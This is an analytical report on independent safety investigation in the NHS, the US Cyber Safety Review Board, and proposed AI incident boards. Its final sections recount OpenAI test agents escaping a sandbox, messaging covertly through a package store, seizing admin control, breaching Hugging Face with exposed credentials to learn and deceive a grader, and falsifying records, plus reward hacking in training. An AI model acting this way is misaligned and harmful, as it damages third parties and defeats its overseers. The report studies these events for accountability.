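Fear of blame did not usually stop staff in the weaker hospital from reporting. Colleagues already knew about any serious event, so staff felt they had to report it. But some avoided stating the true cause, which a count of reports would not have shown.

The better hospital did well until the last stage. One of its nurses described a patient who arrived with five medicines although the family doctor had prescribed ten. Staff kept giving the five, and the patient died. Pharmacists there now stress checking a new patient's medicines, but the nurse said that the computer system did not record why, and that the pharmacists just passed the story on. At the other hospital, an incident with a feeding tube led to a new rule about measuring the tube before each feed. Managers circulated the rule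 for staff to read and sign, but a nurse said nobody had checked whether she had done either. In both hospitals, much of the reminding came from colleagues, who sometimes gave conflicting versions of the rule.

The study relied on what frontline staff said, and Monazam Tabrizi and Masri would have liked to know more about managers' views. It also did not count how often incidents recurred, and two hospitals cannot represent the NHS. Still, the comparison weakens the common explanation that fear of blame is the main obstacle to learning. If it were, the hospital where staff felt safe should have been able to stop incidents from recurring, but according to Monazam Tabrizi and Masri, the same incidents came back there too.

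### The case for an outside investigator

Even a well-run hospital can't fix some hazards on its own. Suppose a nurse gives an overdose because two makes of infusion pump display the dose in different units. Her hospital can retrain her, but it can't redesign the pump, and it may never learn that nurses elsewhere have made the same error. Hospitals also varied greatly in how they investigated themselves. Peter Walsh of Action against Medical Accidents, a charity for harmed patients, told the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee that he saw some good practice and some very poor investigations. He said the most common problem was a failure to involve patients properly.

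Macrae and Vincent proposed a permanent, expert body that would investigate across the whole health service, as such bodies already did in aviation. The existing alternatives had limitations. According to *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?* (Crompton, Waring and colleagues, 2024), regulators mostly check whether an organisation complies with standards, and public inquiries can make far-reaching recommendations but are too slow and expensive for routine use. Regulators' own decisions may also have contributed to the harm being investigated.

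In *Independent safety investigation*, a reply to Macrae and Vincent, Mike Buttolph (2015) pointed out a flaw in the comparison with transport. The British air, rail and marine investigators report to the transport secretary, who does not run the airlines, railways or ships, whereas the health secretary runs the NHS. An investigating body that answers to the health secretary may therefore have to criticise its own sponsor. According to UK Parliament's *Investigating clinical incidents in the NHS report*, the select committee proposed to avoid this by making the new body directly accountable to Parliament and independent of hospitals, regulators and those who pay for care.

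The government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) quickly, and with less independence than its advisers had recommended. In 2016, an Expert Advisory Group recommended that primary legislation should guarantee the body's independence, and that it should look for causes without apportioning blame or liability. HSIB began work in April 2017 without such a law. Macrae and Vincent (2017), in *A new national safety investigator for healthcare*, called the NHS the first health system in the world to have an agency of this kind. HSIB operated inside the NHS's national management, first under NHS Improvement and later under NHS England, whose policies it sometimes needed to examine.

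Parliament gave the investigator legal independence in the Health and Care Act 2022. In October 2023 HSIB became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which can also investigate private health care. The Act allows HSSIB to demand documents, question people and enter premises. Its reports must not assign blame, and courts cannot normally use them to decide liability. At the same time, HSIB's maternity programme, which had replaced hospitals' own investigations of certain births, moved to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects and rates hospitals.

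A new legal status alone could not improve the investigations. Crompton and colleagues interviewed 33 people inside and outside HSIB between 2019 and 2021, and staff described choosing cases without a clear system and drawing national lessons partly from "hunches". One participant recalled that investigators at one hospital only held a meeting and asked for some documents by email. HSIB had started to tackle these weaknesses, with a panel to scrutinise its choice of cases and a group to compare methods. The study is unlikely to have been unfairly hostile, because HSSIB's chief executive co-wrote it and HSIB's leaders helped to design it.

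The national remit suits technology because many hospitals use the same products. HSIB investigated the equipment used to monitor babies' heart rates continuously during labour, and HSSIB has examined the online consultation tools patients use to contact general practices. An AI tool that misreads scans would present the same difficulty as the infusion pump, since each hospital would see only the few errors that occurred there.

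### Safe space and the families' objection

HSSIB's investigators depend on healthcare staff telling them things that could damage a career. The 2022 Act therefore created a legal safe space. HSSIB staff commit an offence if they disclose protected material, such as a witness's statement, without a lawful reason. They may disclose it to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. Anyone else who wants it, including a coroner investigating a death, must apply to the High Court, which must weigh the interests of justice against the risk of deterring future witnesses and so harming patient safety. The NTSB, by contrast, published what Uber's operator had told it. A safe space differs from a safe harbour, which protects an organisation that reports its own incident.

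Bereaved families and their advocates object that this confidentiality keeps the truth from the people with the best claim to it. A nurse might tell HSSIB that nobody answered her calls for help, and the patient's parents might never read her words. English hospitals have a legal duty of candour to tell patients when care has gone seriously wrong, so it seems odd for another part of the system to promise confidentiality about the same event. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a legal analysis, sets out the strongest defence of confidentiality, that everyone who uses the health service benefits from what is learned. It then argues that this defence rests on assumptions without evidence. More candid interviews would not necessarily make care safer, and a member of HSIB's advisory panel had conceded that the benefit was untested.

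Macrae replies that safe space covers much less than its critics fear. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *New NHS safety investigator must become fully independent body* (2017), he limited it to information generated solely for the safety investigation, such as witness statements and investigators' notes. Patients can still obtain their medical records, and coroners and the police can still question the same witnesses. He warned in *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning* (2018) that, without protection, staff might see investigators as gathering evidence for prosecutors and respond defensively. Macrae has an interest here because his research helped bring about HSIB and he was its researcher-in-residence at the time.

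Some evidence supports his prediction. The staff at the low-performing hospital who disguised the causes of incidents were responding to blame, as he describes. HSIB's investigators also told Crompton and colleagues that people visibly relaxed when they heard that the investigators were not from a regulator. But these are impressions, and neither study compared what witnesses say with and without legal protection.

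The reply is weaker on what families can find out by other means, because it relies on the hospital or an inquest giving them an honest account. Poor local investigations were a large part of the reason for creating HSIB. Parliament at least kept the exception narrow. The government's 2017 draft bill would have let approved hospitals run their own safe-space investigations. A hospital could have used the protection to withhold evidence of its own mistakes, and ministers dropped the idea after a parliamentary committee opposed it.

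### What became of the recommendations

HSSIB cannot order anyone to change, but it can require the organisations it addresses to reply in writing, and it publishes the replies. In HSIB's early years, no organisation was clearly responsible for checking whether HSIB's recommendations were carried out, and one outsider told Crompton and colleagues that only organisations with "teeth" could get recommendations implemented.

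Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, graded 39 recommendations from a sample of HSIB reports from 2021 and 2022. They used a scale developed for American veterans' hospitals, which ranks a measure by how effective it is and how little it depends on people remembering to comply. For example, a new policy or training course is weak, while a connector that physically cannot fit the wrong tube is strong. They rated 36 recommendations as weak, three as intermediate and none as strong. HSIB also worded its recommendations mildly, asking organisations to "consider" or "review" something and seldom saying who should do it or what it would cost.

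A national body may reasonably ask another national body for a policy and expect hospitals to turn it into something stronger. Peerally and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not study what happened to the recommendations on the wards. But Monazam Tabrizi and Masri's findings give little reason to expect that hospitals will strengthen the policy, since writing one was the part that the hospitals they studied could already do.

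To find out why the recommendations were so mild, Peerally and colleagues held discussions with 12 HSSIB investigators and interviewed 11 senior people at organisations that receive the recommendations. The investigators tried to involve recipients early to avoid surprises. Some softened their proposals when told that these were unachievable or that there was no money or political will for them. Recipients complained that HSSIB consulted them too late and made no business case. They also received far too many recommendations from other bodies. One described "drowning" in them and said that those outside existing plans ended up in the bin. HSSIB had itself reviewed this overload in a 2024 report, *Recommendations but no action*.

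Publication puts less pressure on these organisations than the investigators hoped. A critical report can embarrass a national body or come up at an inquest, but managers there answer mainly to regulators and their own superiors, who judge them on other things. One investigator said that a reply sometimes sounded positive but made it obvious that the organisation was not going to do anything. In large national bodies, investigators often struggled even to find the person with the authority to act.

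Peerally and colleagues suggest giving each recommendation costs and a named senior owner, and asking for a second reply after 12 months. They also suggest that investigators settle their findings before discussing feasibility, so that recipients could influence the recommendations but not the findings. These changes are cheap and worth trying, but they would not provide the money that investigators were told was missing.

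### The plan to merge the investigator with a regulator

In July 2025 a government review led by Penny Dash proposed moving HSSIB's functions into the CQC. The review aimed to coordinate and simplify the many organisations responsible for patient safety. Ministers put the transfer into the Health Bill in May 2026, along with the abolition of NHS England. The health secretary, James Murray, told MPs that the bill would streamline and consolidate safety functions and make the system more effective (James, Llewelyn and colleagues, *Streeting calls on Government to ‘face down’ powerful interests over NHS data*).

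His case had some basis, because recipients were overwhelmed and the CQC has enforcement powers that HSSIB lacks. A finding backed by an inspector's rating would probably get a manager's attention faster than a published letter.

Opponents of the transfer thought it would make witnesses less candid. Members of a network of patient-safety managers doubted that staff would speak freely to an organisation that could also punish their employer, even if the law still protected their statements, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). They also feared a conflict of interest, because the CQC would have to investigate itself if weak inspection had contributed to a patient's death. Macrae objected too, as did Bernard Jenkin, the Conservative MP who had chaired the select committee behind the original proposal.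 In the Commons debate, Labour members joined the opposition in asking ministers to keep an independent investigator.

The overload of recommendations does not in itself require merging HSSIB into the CQC. Peerally and colleagues proposed that the health department or the National Quality Board, which brings the main national health bodies together, should keep a single list of recommendations, remove duplicates and put the rest in order. They warned that a merger that did not protect HSSIB's independence would only move the conflict between learning and compliance inside one organisation.

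The bill passed through the Commons in September 2026 with the transfer still in it. The government dropped the transfer in October, while the House of Lords was examining the bill. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet, updated on 22 October, states that the proposals now preserve HSSIB's current status in legislation. The bill was still before the Lords in mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026).

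The Expert Advisory Group's insistence on primary legislation proved useful in this dispute. Ministers needed Parliament's consent to abolish a body that Parliament had created, which gave its defenders more than a year to argue for keeping it. HSIB, which existed by ministerial direction until 2023, would not have had this protection.

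## The US Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the United States' national investigator for cyberattacks, lacked this kind of protection because President Biden created it by executive order, without an act of Congress. It published three reports, one of which led Microsoft to promise publicly to put security first. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members during their fourth review. Senator Ed Markey has since proposed a replacement that would also investigate AI agents that break into computer systems.

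### How the board worked

Biden signed the order in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced the first members in February 2022. The order's drafters loosely modelled the board on the NTSB, the transport investigator, but made it an advisory body with part-time members. Under DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022), the secretary of homeland security could renew the board every two years.

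Senior officials from bodies such as the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the FBI served on the board with security experts from private companies. Robert Silvers, the DHS under secretary for policy, was the chair, and Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google, was his deputy, according to Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership*. Members who left in 2024 included employees of Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members*.

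The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian networks, appointed the standing members in coordination with the under secretary for policy, who chaired the board and so had a say in its membership. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), an official FAQ, sets out the conflict-of-interest rules. Private-sector members served in a personal capacity and had to disclose their finances. If a review touched a member's employer, its competitors or the member's investments, career ethics lawyers at DHS decided whether that member had to stand aside.

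Only the president, the secretary or CISA's director could order a review, so the board could not choose its own cases. The secretary had to convene the board after an incident serious enough to trigger a formal federal response group. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on people agreeing to talk. People from about 100 companies and other organisations did so in its first two reviews.

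### SolarWinds, Log4j and Lapsus$

Biden's order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion. Russian government hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds and used it to break into federal agencies' networks in 2020. The board never carried out that review. The White House and DHS decided it should begin instead with a newly discovered flaw in a program called Log4j, which they considered more urgent.

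Officials had a reasonable argument for not having the board review the SolarWinds hack. CISA's criteria for choosing incidents include whether others have already analysed them at length, and by 2022 security companies and congressional committees had published a great deal about SolarWinds. But in 2024 Renee Dudley reported for ProPublica that a Microsoft employee had warned colleagues for years about a weakness in a Microsoft product that the Russian hackers later exploited. A review in 2022 might have raised questions about Microsoft's attitude to security a year before Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The board would also have had to examine why federal agencies, some of them with seats on the board, did not notice the intruders. Officials therefore had a stake in whether the review went ahead, though nobody has shown that they avoided it for this reason.

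Log4j is free software, maintained largely by volunteers, that other programs use to record their activity. A flaw disclosed in late 2021 let attackers take over many of those programs by getting them to record a particular line of text. In its July 2022 report, the board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. As a sign of the report's impact, CISA cites a finding by the internet company Cloudflare that Log4j was still a top target for attackers in 2023. The finding supports the board's forecast but does not show that anyone followed the board's advice.

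The board then reviewed Lapsus$, a loose group of extortionists, several of them teenagers, who broke into large companies by simple means. One was SIM swapping, in which an attacker gets a phone company to transfer a victim's number to the attacker's phone and then receives the victim's login codes by text message. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against the practice, and its chairwoman said it was following the board's recommendation. This is the clearest example of a regulator acting on the board's advice, although the commission had proposed such rules in 2021, before the board had any members.

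Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted Biden's order and later sat on the board. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025), he argues that the board should not have reviewed Lapsus$, because the industry already knew the group well and the government had no special insight to add. He thinks the board should investigate specific incidents where its access to the main participants makes a difference.

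### The Microsoft investigation

The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service was such an incident. Hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail service accepts any token with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw made it work for business and government accounts too.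 Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on the service, anywhere in the world. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed it.

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that analysed a log of access to mailboxes. They could see this log only because the department had paid for a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had used stolen login details or compromised devices, and it found the forged tokens ten days later. It then tested 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had stolen the key used to forge them, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still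 did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

From November 2023 Microsoft gave the board briefings and written submissions. The board believed the company had answered all its questions as well as it could, but had no power to demand internal documents to check this. The board also interviewed 20 organisations and asked leading cloud companies about their own security practices.

Although Microsoft cooperated, the board found that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, had failed to detect the theft on its own and lacked safeguards that other cloud companies had. In 2021 it had failed to detect that hackers had compromised the laptop of an employee of a newly acquired company before letting the laptop connect to its network. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed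 that another country's hackers had broken into its corporate email, and the board took this into account even though it was outside its remit. The board also argued that Microsoft must meet the highest standards because so many people depend on its products.

Finally, the board criticised Microsoft for a lack of candour. In September 2023 Microsoft said in a blog post that the stolen key had probably leaked into a file saved when one of its systems crashed. By November it had admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it left other customers with this wrong account of how the hackers got in until 12 March 2024, eight days before the date of the board's report. It corrected the post only after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

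The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors take charge of the security culture, publish a plan with deadlines and hold senior managers to it. It suggested that they consider pausing new features until security had improved substantially. In Argyris's terms, the board was calling for double-loop learning, because it questioned the company's priorities as well as its technical controls. The board also asked all cloud companies to provide basic security logs at no extra charge, so that customers would not need a premium licence to notice an intruder.

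### What Microsoft changed

In a May 2024 memo entitled "Prioritizing security above all else", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company also said that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress on security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report.

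Greene credits the board with moving Microsoft to "dramatic, public action", but he advised the board's chair during the review and is not a neutral judge. Microsoft had announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and the intrusion it disclosed in January 2024 would have put it under pressure even without the board's review. The board probably strengthened and sped up a change that had already begun. Microsoft's dependence on federal customers may also help explain why it cooperated and took the report so seriously. An AI developer with little government business would have less reason to do either.

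Most of the public evidence on what happened next comes from Microsoft's own progress reports. In July 2025 hackers, some of them linked to China, broke into organisations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that an initial patch had not fully fixed. Neither this one failure nor a memo is enough to show whether the culture changed.

### Reviewing competitors and customers

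Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman from New York, objected to industry members sitting on the board. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, he argued that they might curry favour with CISA's director to gain a seat and then investigate their competitors. Neither Congress nor the public could see how CISA selected members or handled recusals, so a company that had suffered an attack might refuse to share information with a board that included its rivals.

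The Microsoft review shows how recusal can help and where it falls short. Adkins worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing, and Dmitri Alperovitch signed the report as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that also competes with Microsoft, but had left it in 2020. The board also relied partly on evidence from other cloud companies when it judged Microsoft's safeguards inadequate. There is little sign that rivalry distorted the findings, since the most damaging facts came from Microsoft itself and the company accepted the criticism. But a company that wanted to contest such a report could have used these connections to question its impartiality.

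Security companies also sell to the government, so a member might have to judge an agency that was her employer's customer. The Washington Times (2024) noted that such conflicts would be hard to eliminate because specialists move between government and industry. Strict recusal can leave the board short of expertise. Greene writes that recusals were frequent and that the board could not easily add voting members to compensate.

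These objections affected the debate about subpoenas. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which the Biden administration sent to Congress that year, would have put the board into law but kept it inside DHS. The administration wanted the board to have a limited subpoena power, with only federal members voting on its use. Garbarino opposed giving the board powers like the NTSB's. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supported subpoenas at a Senate hearing in January 2024 and stressed in his written testimony that the board had to be independent of both industry and government (Herr, 2024). Congress did not pass the bill.

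### Salt Typhoon and the dismissal

In late 2024 the board began to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The companies were still trying to remove the intruders with CISA's help, and they feared that CISA would pass their information to the board. CISA's director appointed the board's members and forwarded its recommendations to the secretary. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* had presented the board's direct path to the secretary and the president as an advantage.

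Greene, by then at CISA, spent months assuring companies that the agency would not quietly pass their information to the board. He calls the failure to separate the board from CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in the design. Companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA, whose only job was to defend them. He recommends moving the board's staff out of CISA and starting reviews only after victims have contained the attack. Crash investigators rarely have to wait like this, because a crash is over when they arrive.

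The review ended in January 2025, immediately after President Trump's inauguration, when DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, citing misuse of resources. This left the government without an independent account of one of the most serious intrusions in its history.

The administration left Biden's order in force, and in September 2025 Greene hoped that it would appoint new members. It had not done so by 20 November 2026, according to *Quo iisti CSRB?* by Rosenzweig (2026), a former DHS official. Within a few days that month, Microsoft's Outlook email failed for nearly a day, aviation authorities grounded flights nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency had outages. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem and the transport secretary blamed a router. Some people suspected a connection with AI, or with the rush to patch flaws that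 AI had discovered. Rosenzweig pointed out that no independent board existed to confirm or refute this.

### Markey's proposed replacement

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and other companies disclosed similar incidents. He argues that the public cannot depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). AI companies give some outside researchers access, but they control the scope, terms and timing of the work.

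The new board would investigate major cyber incidents and publish its findings and recommendations, without assigning fault or liability. According to ExecutiveGov, organisations and individuals could also report near misses through a voluntary, anonymised system. The table compares the bill with the old board's weaknesses.

| Weakness of the old board | What the bill provides | Would it repair the weakness? |
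|---|---|---|
| The administration could dismiss all members at once | A board created by law, with five members confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms | Partly: only Congress could abolish it, but seats could stay empty |
| It could not compel evidence | Subpoena power | Yes |
| Officials chose its cases and passed over SolarWinds | A mandate that includes failures of government oversight | Partly: the board would still coordinate with the commerce secretary |
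| Industry members reviewed competitors and customers | A small confirmed board, with its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts | Largely, though its experts may still come from the same companies |
| Companies saw it as part of CISA | An independent body outside DHS | Yes, but with a link to another department |
| Nobody had to carry out its recommendations | Public reports, but no regulatory power | No |
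| It reviewed only significant incidents | Investigation of near misses and a voluntary reporting system | Yes, if people send in useful reports |

The power to issue subpoenas would make the greatest difference. Greene expects that companies would rarely resist a board with this power, so the board would seldom need to use it. He still wants strict controls, perhaps including approval by officials outside the board. Requiring approval would reassure companies, but it would also let those officials block an inquiry that embarrassed the government.

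Fixed terms would protect board members less than they appear to. Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, who also had a fixed term. A president hostile to the new board could nominate nobody, and the Senate could refuse to confirm his nominees. When Rosenzweig wrote, CISA had been without a confirmed director since January 2025.

The link to the commerce secretary might also create a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department promotes American technology companies, and it houses the federal centre that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. If weak federal testing had contributed to an incident, the board would have to examine the department it coordinates with. This would be a serious problem if the secretary could influence which cases the board reviewed, but a minor one if they only exchanged information.

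The near-miss system would avoid one of the mistakes Macrae found in the NHS, because the reports would go to a body with investigators. But anonymity could prevent the board from following up on a report. Suppose an engineer reports that an AI agent found a way out of its test environment and stopped only because a server crashed. If the board cannot ask her questions, it may not learn which safeguard failed or whether other companies rely on the same one.

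The bill also concerns cybersecurity, which is only one of the ways AI can cause harm. The board would have no obvious reason to investigate a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, or a model that deceived its developer without breaking into anything.

### A rival bill and the prospects in Congress

Garbarino now chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, whose Republican members announced a different plan in November 2026. The ROOT CAUSE Act, sponsored by the Republican Morgan Luttrell and the Democrat Ritchie Torres, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Like Markey's board, it could not regulate anyone or assign liability. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and have rules on conflicts of interest. It would also have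 to publish its criteria for choosing cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

These provisions address Garbarino's complaints about secrecy, and they would make it harder for the board to pass over another incident like SolarWinds without explanation. But the bill would put the new board in CISA, the agency Greene wants to separate the old board from. Companies under attack would have the same reason to worry about what they told CISA as they had in 2024.

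Some Republicans doubt that more legislation is the answer. At a House hearing in early December, they complained that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws, while Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

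Markey's bill had not become law by early December 2026. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it.

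## The investigations of OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The breach prompted Markey's bill. Three accounts of the breach have since appeared. Hugging Face examined its own servers, OpenAI examined its systems and models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, which crash investigators cannot do with a pilot. But OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove material from their report.

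### How the breach came to light

On 7 July OpenAI began a round of ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment, and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' full ability. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by using one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI states that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

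The agents could install software from an internal package store, where they found a way to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet through the same store, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

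Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It shut the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the incident three days later in a blog post that described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to a separate attack, in which agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. While tracing it, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. The two companies compared findings on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its evidence included the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It had discovered that role a week after the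 attack on Hugging Face ended, and might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked its own systems.

Other AI executives called for a fuller account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions at a press event on 23 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and the next day the company promised a technical report. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he wanted the details of the hack released for others to study, along with $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. The Cyber Safety Review Board had had no members since January 2025, so much of the pressure for an explanation came from the victim and from OpenAI's competitors. (Whether any law required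 OpenAI to report the breach is a separate question.)

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's own report describes warnings that began two months earlier. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in the package store. On 26 May, some of them got onto the internet and used exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. At about that time, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

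On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an earlier round of ExploitGym. They found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store.

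OpenAI then rebuilt the store, removed a shared login that the agents had exploited and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

The agents had done little damage outside OpenAI before July, so the June compromise was in effect a near miss for the breach that followed. The repair was single-loop learning in Argyris's sense. OpenAI closed particular holes, but its report does not describe anyone asking whether it was safe to resume giving impossible tasks to agents it had trained to be persistent. The report acknowledges that incident-response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time, although their own responders had linked it to the tests on 27 June. This looks like the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe. OpenAI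 concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What each account could see

Hugging Face investigated the breach as its victim. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, reports that a Chinese open-source model assisted in the defence. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done on its servers, but it could not learn from server logs why they had attacked or how OpenAI had trained them.

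OpenAI had access to the most evidence, because it held the records of both training and testing. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run for the main model in the attack. That model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to work persistently and collaborate with other agents.

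OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. OpenAI's outside lawyers had hired these advisers to assist them, an arrangement that often lets a company keep the advisers' work confidential. Like Cruise, OpenAI chose its own reviewers and published the result. But OpenAI's advisers did not publish a report under their own name, so outsiders cannot tell which findings CrowdStrike confirmed.

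METR concentrated on the agents' reasoning and found that they had quickly worked out how to generate the flags. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Early press coverage, including Fortune's, had wrongly said that the agents attacked to steal the answers to their test.

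This correction affects the remedy, because a developer can hide the answers better if agents only want answers, but must also protect its graders and records if they want to deceive whoever grades them. The evidence for the agents' motives is fairly strong but imprecise. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail.

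METR also found that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but that this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another asked the message board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. A fellow agent refused, saying this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), even though the agents were already using stolen access to other people's computers. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

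| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investigators could examine | Its own servers and logs | OpenAI's systems, staff, and records of training and testing | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the main message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| What they were first or best placed to reveal | The breach itself | Missed warnings, causes in training, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems | The agents' motives, their organisation and their falsified records |
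| Who controlled publication | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR, subject to OpenAI's right to redact |

The accounts disagree on some points. METR describes an agent finding two working sets of Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, whereas OpenAI found that models had never solved 22 per cent. The second difference may come from different definitions, but only a single inquiry with access to all the records could settle both. OpenAI read and commented on several drafts of METR's report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and under its terms could not check OpenAI's claims.

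### The terms of the METR inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. The original plan was a two-day visit to OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator control of the package store that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. That period excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

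On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked METR to add the seventh, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a reasonable question, and METR answered that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. But the question directed attention to the test, while other questions about OpenAI's conduct remained outside the investigation's scope.

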